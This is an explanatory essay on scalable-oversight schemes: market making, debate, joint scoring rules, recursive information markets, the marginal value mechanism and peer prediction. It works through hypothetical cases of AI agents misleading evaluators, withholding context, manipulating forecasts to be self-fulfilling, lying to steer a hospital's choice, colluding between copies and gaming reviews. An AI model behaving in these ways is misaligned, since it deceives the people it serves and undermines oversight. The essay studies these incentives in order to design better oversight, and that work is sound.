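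Shah also offered a reason why circles might not matter much. Most true claims can be supported in many ways, and a false answer survives only if M is wrong in a matching way along every one of them. Adv could earn a large reward by finding a single argument outside the circle and using it to break the circle. Hubinger made the same point and proposed another safeguard: picking some of the quoted answers during training and running the whole procedure on those questions too. Another commenter suggested that H should give more weight to arguments from simpler cases, because a partly trained M is more reliable there. If M gives 143 as the sum of all the numbers but the last, and the last is 12, then H should favour 155 over a total that Adv reached by subtracting from a longer list's total. Correct answers would then spread from easy questions to harder ones. The commenter conceded that this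 is less natural outside mathematics.

Even without circles, small errors could add up. One participant asked what happens if M is right only part of the time. Suppose M has an independent 1% chance of error on each of the 1,023 additions needed to sum 1,024 numbers. The chance that every addition is right is 0.99¹⁰²³, or about 3 in 100,000, so H would almost certainly grade M's answer for the full list against a wrong total. Hubinger answered that the result applies in the limit of unlimited training data, where M has already learned the shorter lists perfectly. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but developers would still need M to be nearly perfect on each level before it could learn much from the next.

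Shah thought debate was better protected against circular arguments, because debaters lay out a whole line of argument and an opponent can point out that it has returned to its starting point. This fails if the circle is longer than the debate. A commenter described a rule meant for that case, under which debaters give up some of their score to have a claim examined further, and the judge ignores any disputed claim that never reaches something checkable. A debater with a sound argument can keep giving up score because it will eventually win, whereas one with a circular argument loses score repeatedly without reaching anything checkable. The best a dishonest debater can do is refuse to give up score, which leaves the judge with two unsupported answers. Market making has no opponent who must defend a rival answer, although a later Adv could play a similar role if it noticed the circle and had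 enough rounds to expose it.

### A trader who earns nothing when the market is right

Shah doubted that training would lead to correct answers even if H weighed arguments sensibly and nobody argued in circles, because Adv earns nothing once M is right from the start.

Shah's example is a row of coins, and the question is how many landed heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but H sees only the coins that Adv reveals, one per round. H estimates the total by counting the heads seen so far and adding half a head for each unseen coin, so each revealed coin moves the estimate by 0.5, up for a head and down for a tail.

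Suppose 60 of 100 coins landed heads and there are ten rounds. H starts at 50. If Adv reveals coins at random, H will finish at 51 on average, because about six of the ten coins will be heads and four tails. M's training rewards it for predicting H's final answer, so its best forecast is about 51, even though M can see that the true answer is 60.

Adv can keep earning in this situation. If the first coin is a head, M's average forecast rises by 0.36, and if it is a tail, the forecast falls by 0.55, for an average movement of 0.44. With a very long row of fair coins, the average movement approaches 0.5 in every round. Predictable arguments would earn Adv less, but Adv can profit by breaking whatever pattern M learns to expect. If Adv revealed only heads, H would always finish at 55, M would learn to forecast 55 at once, and further heads would not change its forecast. A single tail would then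 pull H's final answer down to 54, and Adv would earn 1 for revealing it.

Hubinger again answered that Adv could quote M, for instance by showing H that M outputs "no" when asked whether a certain argument should convince H. Shah accepted that if H can trust M's answers and the training works, market making could solve any computable problem. H could also follow a special strategy for counting coins, much like the one for adding numbers. But Shah did not think it reasonable to assume that H would find such a strategy for every question a developer might ask.

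More rounds would let H see every coin, but Shah thought Adv might still learn to reveal nothing some of the time. Adv gets no reward if it reveals everything, because M can then predict the true count. If Adv reveals a coin only with some probability, M cannot predict what H will finally believe, and Adv gets some reward each round.

Hubinger called this behaviour highly non-myopic. Shah disagreed, because Adv would also earn more in each single round. They were using "myopic" differently. Shah compared whole policies by how much each would earn Adv per round once M had adapted to it. Hubinger meant a trader that takes M as it is and picks the argument that will move it most now. Such a trader follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, and Adv's argument cannot cause a prediction that M has already made. A trader that stays silent so that the M it faces is less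 certain is reasoning about how its own policy shaped M's training, which Hubinger regards as a form of non-myopia. The distinction also matters to Hubinger because a trader reasoning in Shah's way could still become deceptive even if it cared only about the current step.

A smaller example suggests that Hubinger's kind of myopia would not be enough. Suppose a single coin landed heads, and Adv has one round to reveal it or stay silent. H's final prediction that the coin landed heads will be 1 if Adv reveals it and 0.5 otherwise. If Adv always reveals the coin, M learns to open at 1. Revealing the coin then earns Adv nothing, while staying silent earns 0.5 because H finishes 0.5 away from M's prediction. Adv has this incentive to stay silent even if it doesn't consider M's training. If Adv stays silent, M learns to open lower. The two are in equilibrium when M opens at 0.75 and Adv reveals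 the coin half of the time, because either choice then moves the prediction by 0.25.

Spare rounds reduce the error because M responds less to Adv's silence now if Adv might still reveal the coin later. At equilibrium, M opens at 0.875 with two rounds and at 0.984 with five. M gets close to the truth here because H needs to see only one coin. With the row of 100 coins and ten rounds, there are no spare rounds.

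Gho and colleagues say that market making turns truth-seeking into an equilibrium of incentives. With one coin and one round, Adv always revealing the coin and M always predicting the truth is not an equilibrium, because Adv can gain by changing its behaviour.

### Training the right kind of trader

Shah also asked how a developer would train a trader that is myopic in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger suggested starting with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. This would remove the incentives against the right kind of myopia if each argument were credited only for its own step. Guaranteeing that myopia would also require the oversight and cross-examination already in the proposal, and Hubinger said it was "pretty unknown" whether those would work.

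Shah thought this was the part of the scheme most likely to break. Shah guessed that M would not end up reporting the true number of heads, even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. In debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, and Shah thought one could prove that training a debater against itself converges to an equilibrium. Adv and M do not have this zero-sum relation, because Adv's reward depends on M's movement while M's loss depends on H. Adv's arguments also change what Adv will face in the next round, although a myopic Adv is supposed to ignore that. Shah saw no well-defined problem that Adv's training would be solving, which makes it hard to prove anything about the outcome.

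Adv can only reveal or hide coins, but real arguments can also mislead. Shah imagined 100 numbers that add up to about 1,000. Adv claims to have picked two at random and got 20 and 30, which suggests a total of about 2,500. In fact, Adv deliberately picked two of the largest numbers. If the argument shifts H's answer even slightly, Adv can exploit an M that predicts 1,000. More generally, according to Shah, no fixed prediction is stable, even a true one, if Adv can always say something that would make H give a different answer.

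Hubinger replied that fooling H for a while does no harm if another argument corrects the mistake. M would learn that H ends up at the right answer and would stop reacting to the misleading sample. Shah answered that this works only if the corrections fit in the transcript. Refuting a bad argument can take more work than making it, so the number of rounds matters again, as does the order in which Adv makes its points.

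The UK AI Security Institute still treats the general question as open. Its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* includes the questions of when oversight methods have desirable equilibria and when such methods are provably impossible.

### Stable beliefs that are false

M can settle on a false answer if no correction exists or if H finds none convincing. Hubinger acknowledged in the original post that, as in debate, H might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. Cross-examination does not rule this out, because an argument can mislead without containing a lie.

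Suppose a claim is false, but the best case for it leaves H assigning it a probability of 0.70 even after hearing every rebuttal. M learns to open at 0.70, and no argument changes that number. The developer cannot distinguish this from a true claim that H is still somewhat unsure about.

In a market settled by an observed outcome, a trader who knew the price was wrong would have a reason to correct it. Under an LMSR with *b* = 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.70 to 0.20 gains 98.1 if the claim is false. If H's opinion settles the market instead, the same trade loses 58.3 on average, because the payoff depends on predicting H's opinion and the trader got that wrong despite being right about the claim.

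A commenter named Ofer described an extreme version, in which Adv's first argument manipulates H into changing their mind and reading nothing else. Later arguments could not correct the mistake because H would never see them. Ofer noted that debate is vulnerable to the same attack. In market making, the attack would also give Adv the largest possible reward the first time it worked, because M would not have predicted it.

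Hubinger was unsure whether the scheme's intended result would be good even if training achieved it perfectly. Some bad arguments might remain more convincing to H than any good one, whatever counterarguments H had heard. Hubinger still thought, though not strongly, that market making would probably do better than debate on this problem.

Some questions may not have a stable answer within any practical time. Another commenter asked what M would do with a question like "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" put to an educated person in 1690. People have argued about it for centuries without settling on an answer. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what H thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on H's background and temperament. The prediction would do less damage if H kept their probability near 0.5 until the arguments ran out, but the commenter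 doubted that most people could.

Hubinger's plan of running each question until M's prediction settles would avoid the fixed cutoff, but some questions might take too long. The commenter suggested discarding those. M would then have to extrapolate to slower questions after training, and Hubinger could not say whether it would. Based on simple reasoning about which models best fit the training data, Hubinger thought M would probably turn out deceptive or otherwise unlike the intended model unless the developer inspected it during training. Even an M that tried to report H's eventual opinion might predict some average of H's opinions after different lengths of argument. A user who asked about a new and difficult political question could not tell that average from H's considered view.

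### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

To handle hard questions, Hubinger has Adv show M's predictions to H. If Adv can quote M on the question H is judging, M's forecast may change the opinion it is supposed to forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. A forecast that prices will rise gives people a reason to buy, which makes prices rise.

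Researchers call such forecasts performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the prediction is public. They found that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

Suppose H would give a claim a probability of 0.60 without help, but averages that with whatever M predicts. If M predicts *r*, H finishes at

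$$f(r) = \frac{0.60 + r}{2}$$

The only fixed point is 0.60, where M's loss is 0.673. If M predicts 0.82, H moves to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.638, close to its minimum. M does better by exaggerating because a more confident H is easier to predict. If H adopts M's forecast, every forecast is a fixed point, and M can bring its loss to zero by predicting 0 or 1, whatever the facts are.

Ordinary training would not push M directly towards this, because such training treats H's final estimate as a fixed target. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways it could happen anyway. A model may have learned to search for the prediction with the best expected score, developers may keep whichever of several models scored best, or a model trained on historical data may behave differently once its forecasts can influence events.

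Hudson's example of the harm is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%. With that forecast, the hospital withholds the extra care and most of these patients die. Any forecast closer to the resulting 90% risk would trigger the care.

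The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and choose the better option, but the forecaster could still influence the choice by lying. If the forecaster honestly reports a 90% risk of death without the care and a 20% risk with it, the hospital gives the care, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.500. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds it, and the expected score rises to −0.325 because death is easier to predict without the care. The hospital never gives the care, so it never discovers the lie. Hudson builds on an earlier proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can solve this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

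### What competition between forecasters can fix

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and pay each one for beating the others. With *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* receives

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

where each *s* is that forecaster's score under an ordinary proper scoring rule, for the option that the decision-maker took. The payments add up to zero. Making the outcome more predictable raises everybody's score by the same amount, so it no longer benefits anyone.

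The decision-maker also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. If one forecaster lies and gives a 95% risk of death with care, while the other honestly gives 20%, the hospital uses the 20% and gives the care. The liar then scores −2.41 against the rival's −0.50, so the liar loses 1.91 to the rival. If both had lied, either could have gained the same amount by telling the truth.

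Hudson proved that under this rule, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the truly best option and all the forecasters report honestly about that option. The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other options, though small errors may remain in those reports. Hudson also proved that only payments of this zero-sum form can achieve this result, again among rules that treat all outcomes alike, and concludes that such honesty is unlikely to appear by accident.

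Results from toy experiments matched the theory. Hudson trained small networks to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions, while a simulated decision-maker chose among the actions. Networks without a competitor became better at predicting the outcomes of whichever action the decision-maker took and worse at predicting those of the other actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks with zero-sum payments became more accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker did better. Zero-sum training also removed manipulative behaviour that a network had already learned.

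Applying this to M is difficult because the theorem requires all the forecasters to know the true probabilities. Hudson's longer post, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* (2024), gives the example of a forecaster that knows nothing and rates every outcome as equally likely. Its score is the same whatever happens, so it no longer cancels its rival's gain from steering the decision. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and became sceptical that one exists. Two copies of M would come close to satisfying the theorem's condition, provided that each treats only its own forecast as under its control, but Hudson regards ensuring that as an open problem.

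Market making also lacks the decision that the theorem depends on. In the hospital, a forecast affects the patient only through the choice of treatment, so asking for a separate forecast for each treatment accounts for that influence. In market making, the outcome being forecast is H's reaction to the forecast. A theorem in Hudson's post is a closer match. It covers forecasts that aren't tied to options, where one forecaster goes first and the rest see its forecast before making theirs. If a fixed point exists, all the forecasters predict the same one in equilibrium, and none prefers one fixed point to another.

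This would help the H who averages, since competing copies of M would report 0.60 instead of 0.82. It would not help the H who adopts M's forecast, because then every number is a fixed point and nothing favours the true one. Hudson therefore calls the result second-best, and warns that the fixed point the forecasters choose could still be disastrous for the person relying on it.

The theorems also assume that forecasters influence events only through their forecasts. A reader of the post pointed out that a forecaster could bribe the leading candidate to drop out of an election and then bet on the runner-up. Hudson agreed that forecasters with other powers could make their own predictions come true, and named market making as a scheme in which agents both predict and influence the outcome. In market making, Adv's only role is to influence the outcome. Competition between copies of M would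 remove M's reason to steer H, but Adv would still write whatever moved the prediction most. And since the outcome is H's opinion, competition could at most produce an honest forecast of what H will think, including H's mistakes.

A simpler precaution is to hide M's forecast on a question from H, who judges that question. This fits Hubinger's wish for M to act as a counterfactual oracle. Adv could still quote M's answers to other questions, so the proof about sums would still work, because it uses only M's answers for shorter lists. But if the quoted answers depended in turn on M's answer to the original question, that forecast could still reach H indirectly.

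In a comment on the post, Hudson proposed combining the two ideas in the opposite direction. Competing forecasters would first predict what will happen, over far more possible outcomes than a person can take in. A process like market making would then help the person understand the forecast. Adv would repeatedly divide the outcomes into finer groups until dividing them further no longer changed the person's decision. The forecast would serve as the ground truth, so Adv could choose which parts of it to reveal but could not make up facts about it. Hudson thought the forecasters should probably be separate models from the one explaining their forecasts, so that the explainer's goal would not affect the predictions.

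## Proofs about paying for information that may later be refuted

In Hubinger's scheme, H judges a claim or writes an answer. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise the idea to any decision, such as which of two drugs to prescribe or whether to accept a piece of code. Participants earn more for information that improves the decision more. But the person deciding has to judge that improvement knowing only what the participants chose to reveal. The paper's main theorem predicts what participants would say if others could refute them before anyone worked out the rewards.

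### What information is worth

Information has value to a decision-maker if it leads to a better choice. Write *U*(*x*) for how well choice *x* turns out, *x*₀ for the choice that looks best without the information, and *x*ᵢ for the choice that looks best with it. To a buyer who has read information *I*, which costs *c*, it is worth

$$V(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(x_I) - U(x_0) \mid I\,\right] - c$$

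The expectation uses the buyer's beliefs after reading the information. Before reading it, the buyer can only average this value over the information's possible contents.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) studies the same formula without the price. In one of its examples, a person should act only if some state of the world is more than 50% likely. News that raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.90 is worth 0.40 because it changes what the person does, but news that raises it from 0.51 to 0.90 is worth nothing.

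A forecast is also a decision, in which the choice is a probability and the utility is its score. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* = 1, and ignoring the price, information that moves a belief from *q* to *p* is worth

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A test has a 25% chance of raising that probability to 40% and a 75% chance of ruling the event out. The first result would be worth 0.311 and the second 0.105, so the test's expected value beforehand is their probability-weighted average, 0.157.

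This value is never negative before the price is subtracted, because the buyer uses the new belief to judge both the old choice and the new one, and the new choice is at least as good by that belief. This is true even when the new belief is further from the truth than the old one.

Frankel and Kamenica also proved that no measure of distance between two beliefs can be the value of information for any decision. In Hubinger's scheme, Adv's reward is the size of the change in M's prediction. This is a distance between beliefs, so it can't equal the benefit of an argument to someone with a decision to make.

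### Buyers that can forget

Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay, a problem economists call Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that if the information is hidden until the buyer pays, buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers with the best information leave the market. It proposes using buyers who can choose to forget whatever they turn down. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents handle the information inside secure hardware, which reveals nothing beyond their final outputs.

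A developer can easily make a language model forget what it has read by deleting the text. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used this in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* to build the Information Bazaar, a simulated market in passages from 725 research papers. A buyer agent starts with a question and a budget, and seller agents offer it passages at set prices. The buyer reads the three most relevant passages, decides which to buy and forgets the rest, and can then ask follow-up questions based on what it bought. The conference version is *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024).

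In a test on 30 questions, one of three passages on offer was certain to contain the answer. GPT-4 bought only that passage 17% more often when it could read the passages than when it saw only paper and section titles. For GPT-3.5 the increase was 5%. In the full market, a GPT-4 judge tended to prefer the answers of buyers that had read passages before paying, especially when they spent more. But the sellers had no strategy and offered whichever passages best matched the question, so the experiment did not test whether reading first protects a buyer from a seller who wants to mislead.

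Rahaman and colleagues also proved that inspection never leaves a buyer worse off, but they assumed that reading a passage cannot make it less desirable. That assumption fails when a passage with a promising title turns out to be useless. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh replaced the proof with a simpler argument that a buyer who reasons correctly expects to gain from inspection on average, because the buyer can always decline to buy. This argument takes the information on offer as given, so it doesn't cover a seller who looks at the facts before deciding which ones to offer.

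### What the seller leaves out

The informant in the earlier example knows a fact that would raise an evaluator's estimate from 10% to 40%, and context that would bring it back to 20%. If the evaluator inspects information and then pays its value, the fact alone earns 0.311, while the fact with its context earns 0.044. The informant makes seven times as much by withholding the context, and inspection does not prevent this because the fact is true and looks valuable to anyone who knows nothing else.

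A sceptical evaluator would ask what the informant had left out. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, reviews economists' work on when such scepticism is enough to make informants reveal their evidence. If informants can prove any true claim, those with the best evidence will reveal it. Silence then makes the others look worse, so the best of them reveal their evidence too, and this continues until nothing worth hiding is left. The process breaks down when the evaluator is unsure how much evidence the informant has and the informant can't prove that nothing is missing. Jiang's example is a new hedge fund that shows only its most recent returns to investors who don't know when it began trading, and so can't tell whether it is hiding a bad start.

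Suppose half of the informants who offer the bare fact are hiding the context, and the other half know nothing more. The evaluator should settle on 30%. This is unfair to the informants with nothing to hide, and it does not make the others reveal the context, because hiding it still earns them 0.154, compared with 0.044 for revealing it.

People are often even less sceptical than this. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), informants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

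### Asking the market about its own offers

The evaluator could instead pay someone else to supply the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built the Recursive Inspection Protocol on the Information Bazaar. In this protocol, the buyer's agent goes back to the market and asks for information about the offer before it buys anything.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to eat more legumes and expects the change to leave them 2 points worse off. A seller offers a study for 5 points. The buyer's agent reads it and now expects the change to be worth 10 points, so the study seems to be worth 10 − 5 = 5. The agent then consults the market on whether to buy the study. A second seller offers a reanalysis for 1 point, which shows that the legume-eaters in the study were also richer. Given both documents, the change would leave the buyer 1 point worse off. Buying the study and acting on it would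 therefore leave the buyer 6 points worse off, 5 from the price and 1 from the change. The reanalysis prevents this loss for 1 point, so it is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Another agent, which can also consult the market, decides whether to buy the reanalysis. If nobody challenges the reanalysis, the agents buy it and decline the study, and the buyer's diet stays the same.

Pallavi Sudhir outlined such a market in an earlier post, *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, as an alternative to RLHF. The model being trained is the seller, and its profit is its reward. Sellers bid for the buyer's attention, and the winning bid has to cover the cost of considering the offer. The post also identifies a leak that forgetting doesn't prevent. People are more likely to buy information confirming that Bigfoot exists than information denying it, so anyone who learns that a buyer paid can guess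 the information's content. In training, developers can limit the leak by controlling which agents see what.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that the recursive inspection protocol maximizes the buyer's expected utility among all rules that decide what to buy at each level using the information available at that level and the choices made at deeper levels. They start with any such rule and replace it with the protocol's rule one level at a time. No replacement lowers the buyer's expected utility, because the protocol always makes the choice that looks best given what the agent at that level knows. Once every level uses the protocol's rule, the buyer does at least as well on average as under the original rule.

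The theorem concerns how well a buyer chooses from the information on offer. It does not establish that sellers will offer the most useful information, or that any particular purchase will turn out well. It also leaves out the cost of inspection, and if inspection were free, a buyer would always want to inspect one level deeper.

### Settling the rewards at the end

Recursive inspection suits sellers who already have their information and can offer it cheaply. A model in training has to work out new arguments for each question, which is expensive. For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose the marginal value mechanism, in which copies of the model take turns to add information. All the copies know the same things. After each contribution, the evaluator records which decision now looks best. The process stops when the next copy estimates that nothing it could add would earn more than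 staying silent. Only then does the evaluator work out the rewards, using everything the copies have revealed. Contribution number *n* earns

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(x_n) - U(x_{n-1}) \mid \text{all contributions}\,\right] - c_n$$

where *x*ₙ is the decision that looked best after that contribution and *c*ₙ is what the contribution cost.

In the example of the withheld context, the evaluator ends at 0.20 if both pieces come out. With costs left out, the copy that gave the bare fact earns

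$$0.2\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.8\log\frac{0.6}{0.9} = -0.047$$

and the copy that added the context earns

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.6} = 0.092$$

A copy that gave both pieces at once would earn the sum, 0.044. For forecasts, the mechanism amounts to a market scoring rule that uses the evaluator's final belief instead of the outcome.

Settling at the end also removes the extra profit from revealing evidence one piece at a time. In the earlier example, Adv has three facts and swings the forecast from 0.3 to 0.7, back to 0.3 and up to 0.7 again. If the evaluator paid the value after inspection at each step, Adv would earn 0.339 for every swing, for a total of 1.017. Under the marginal value mechanism, Adv earns 0.339, −0.339 and 0.339, for a total of 0.339, the same as for revealing all three facts together.

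### Why only the first copy speaks

The theorem describes a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no copy can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the exchange, even points the exchange would never normally reach. It relies on a property called inextensibility. A contribution extends an answer if it looks worth its cost after the evaluator has read it. An answer is inextensible if nobody can extend it, or if every extension has a reply that leaves the whole exchange inextensible. The idea comes from debate, where an opening argument is strong if its defender can answer every objection.

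In equilibrium, the first copy gives an inextensible answer and every later copy stays silent. If several answers are inextensible, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable to an evaluator who has read nothing else.

In the example, the first copy gives both the fact and its context, which together earn 0.044. The bare fact would earn 0.311 if nothing followed it, but it is not inextensible, because the next copy could earn 0.092 by adding the context and leave the first copy with a loss. Silence would earn nothing. The evaluator reads one complete answer and never sees a refutation, because the first copy included the context to avoid one.

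The proof works backwards from the end of the exchange. A copy that stays silent leaves the decision unchanged and pays nothing, so it always earns zero. A copy will speak only if it expects to earn at least zero after all the replies. No copy will raise an objection if doing so would provoke a reply that makes the copy's reward negative. An answer that has such a reply to every objection therefore ends the exchange.

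The first copy also has no reason to leave useful points for later copies. It knows everything they know, so it could include their contributions in its own answer. It would then earn their rewards as well as its own, and theirs are never negative because a copy expecting a loss would have stayed silent. Once the first copy has included everything worth adding, no other copy replies, and the evaluator's final knowledge consists of that one answer. The reward is then the value after inspection. The same formula gave the informant a reason to hide the context, but now it can reward only answers that no later copy would gain by replying to.

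The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the evaluator updates correctly on everything the copies reveal and then reassesses each earlier decision in that light. If the context is too technical for the evaluator, the estimate stays at 0.40, the copy that explained the context earns nothing, and the reward for the bare fact is still 0.311. The model also assumes that every contribution is true, so copies can leave things out but cannot invent a study. If they could, the result would depend on the evaluator recognising the invention once another copy had pointed it out.

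Collusion is another danger because the rewards are not zero-sum. Before costs, they add up to the value after inspection of everything revealed, which is 0.311 if only the fact is revealed and 0.044 if the context is revealed too. The copies therefore do better as a group by withholding the context. With only two copies, the first could offer the second 0.15 to withhold it and keep 0.161, and both would be better off.

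Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore place no fixed limit on the number of copies, so another copy could always break the agreement. Each copy that stays silent gives up 0.092, and the first copy has enough to compensate three of them but not four. This argument assumes that each copy cares about its own reward and not the group's. That may not hold for copies of a single model, and only experiments can measure how often language models collude in practice.

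An open-ended supply of copies also complicates the proof, because the proof works backwards from the last move and there may not be one. This problem goes away if the number of relevant facts is finite, since repeating a known fact earns nothing.

### True claims that cost too much to defend

Ideally, the first copy would give the best answer given everything it knows. The evaluator would then choose as if they were as well informed as the AI, which is what the paper means by extrapolating the evaluator's volition. Handing over everything the AI knows would achieve this, but at an enormous cost. The theorem guarantees only that nobody can profitably add to the answer, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which this guarantee is not enough.

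An evaluator has to choose between options A and B. Three arguments are relevant. The second refutes the first, and the third refutes the second. The first two are cheap to produce, and the third costs 100.

| The evaluator has read | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| The first argument | 0 | 1 |
| The first two | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |
| Everything the AI knows | 0 | 1 |

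B is the better option, and the first argument alone would persuade the evaluator to choose it. But if a copy makes that argument, the next copy can refute it and earn 1, minus the small cost of the refutation. Defending the argument would also earn 1 but cost 100, so no copy defends it. The refutation stands and the first copy loses 1. The first copy foresees this and says nothing, so the evaluator chooses A.

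Higher stakes would solve the problem in this case. If the decision mattered 200 times as much, the defence would gain 200 and cost 100, so a copy would be willing to make it. The refutation would then lose 200, so no copy would attempt it. The first copy could make its argument safely, and nobody would have to pay for the defence.

Misleading answers can also go uncorrected when a correction costs more to find than it earns. In the forecasting example, adding the missing context earns 0.092. If finding that context costs 0.10, no copy will add it, and the first copy can collect 0.311 for the bare fact.

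Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore want a limit on how bad the equilibrium answer can be. Write *K* for everything the AI knows and *x*\* for the answer it gives in equilibrium. They hope to prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x^*) \mid K] \;\geq\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[V(x) \mid K] - \varepsilon$$

where *ε* is some measure of the cost of defending the correct answer. Judged by everything the AI knows, its answer would then fall short of the best one by at most that cost. They have not proved such a result or settled on an exact definition of *ε*, though they suggest that it could also serve to compare oversight methods.

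Even if they proved the bound, it would be useful only when the stakes were large compared with the cost of defence. In the example with options A and B, the evaluator loses 1 and the defence costs 100, so the bound would allow the wrong choice. For a decision worth 10,000 with the same cost of defence, the bound would rule out all but small losses.

Researchers working on debate have partly solved a similar problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the false one, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks the problem into subclaims, and the estimator only assigns each one a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and claim that it is too high or too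 low. If neither debater can locate an error, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

This protection makes some true claims impossible to defend. An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, and the estimator gives each an independent 99% chance, the conclusion gets only 37%, yet no single probability is far enough off for the prover to dispute. The protocol rejects such an argument even if it is correct, because it cannot distinguish correct arguments of this kind from false ones with the same structure. An earlier version of the paper's proof used a faulty definition of stability, which three of its authors found and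 corrected.

The guarantee does not carry over to the marginal value mechanism. It limits how much computation the honest side needs in a zero-sum game between two debaters, but the missing bound is on how much the evaluator can lose. The marginal value mechanism does not limit the honest side's effort either. In the example with options A and B, refuting the true claim costs almost nothing, while defending it costs 100.

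## Proofs about markets settled by a later trader's forecast

The marginal value mechanism depends on an evaluator who can follow everything the copies reveal. The self-resolving market of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (revised and published at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2025) doesn't need anyone to judge the evidence, because the last forecast settles most of the bets. The design is a form of peer prediction and has the same main weakness as other peer prediction methods, since people can coordinate on something other than the truth.

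### Paying people to agree

The simplest way to pay for answers that nobody can check is to pay two people when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) traces this idea to a computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same label. The game rewards guessing what the other player will type, so a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

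Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, takes into account what each person's private judgement implies about other people's judgements. Suppose reviewers judge whether an AI system's answers are right. Half of the answers are right, and each reviewer is correct 80% of the time, independently of the others. A reviewer who thinks an answer is right should expect another reviewer to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The sponsor converts a report of "right" into a forecast of 0.68 that the other reviewer will also say "right", converts "wrong" into a forecast of 0.32, and pays the forecast's logarithmic score. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who thinks the answer is right expects a score of −0.627 for reporting "right" and −0.898 for reporting "wrong".

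Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but the reviewers can score higher by all saying "right" without reading anything. Each then scores −0.386, and a reviewer who deviated would score −1.139. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same report whatever they know. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain that peer prediction always has such equilibria because it can reward people only for coordinating.

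Later schemes make this kind of coordination less profitable by comparing reports on several questions. One pays 1 when two reviewers agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their reports match across different questions. Honest reviewers agree on 68% of shared questions and match by chance on 50% of different ones, so they earn 0.18 on average. Reviewers who always say "right" earn 1 − 1 = 0 because their reports always match.

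Gao and colleagues showed that reviewers can game this scheme too. Suppose half of the answers are long, and reviewers report "right" for long answers and "wrong" for short ones. They always agree on the same answer and match half the time on different answers, so each earns 0.50 without judging whether any answer is right. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme can guarantee that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium in every setting if it uses only the reports, is designed without knowing how people's judgements are distributed, and collects judgements that take effort. Such a scheme cannot distinguish the intended judgement from any other feature that everyone can see.

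Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a newer scheme to language models. An expert, which can be a much weaker model, predicts participant *t*'s answer before and after reading participant *s*'s answer. Participant *s* earns the improvement:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

If all the models share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. This doesn't contradict the result of Gao and colleagues, because the proof assumes that each participant has a single private answer and no feature to coordinate on that takes little effort to observe.

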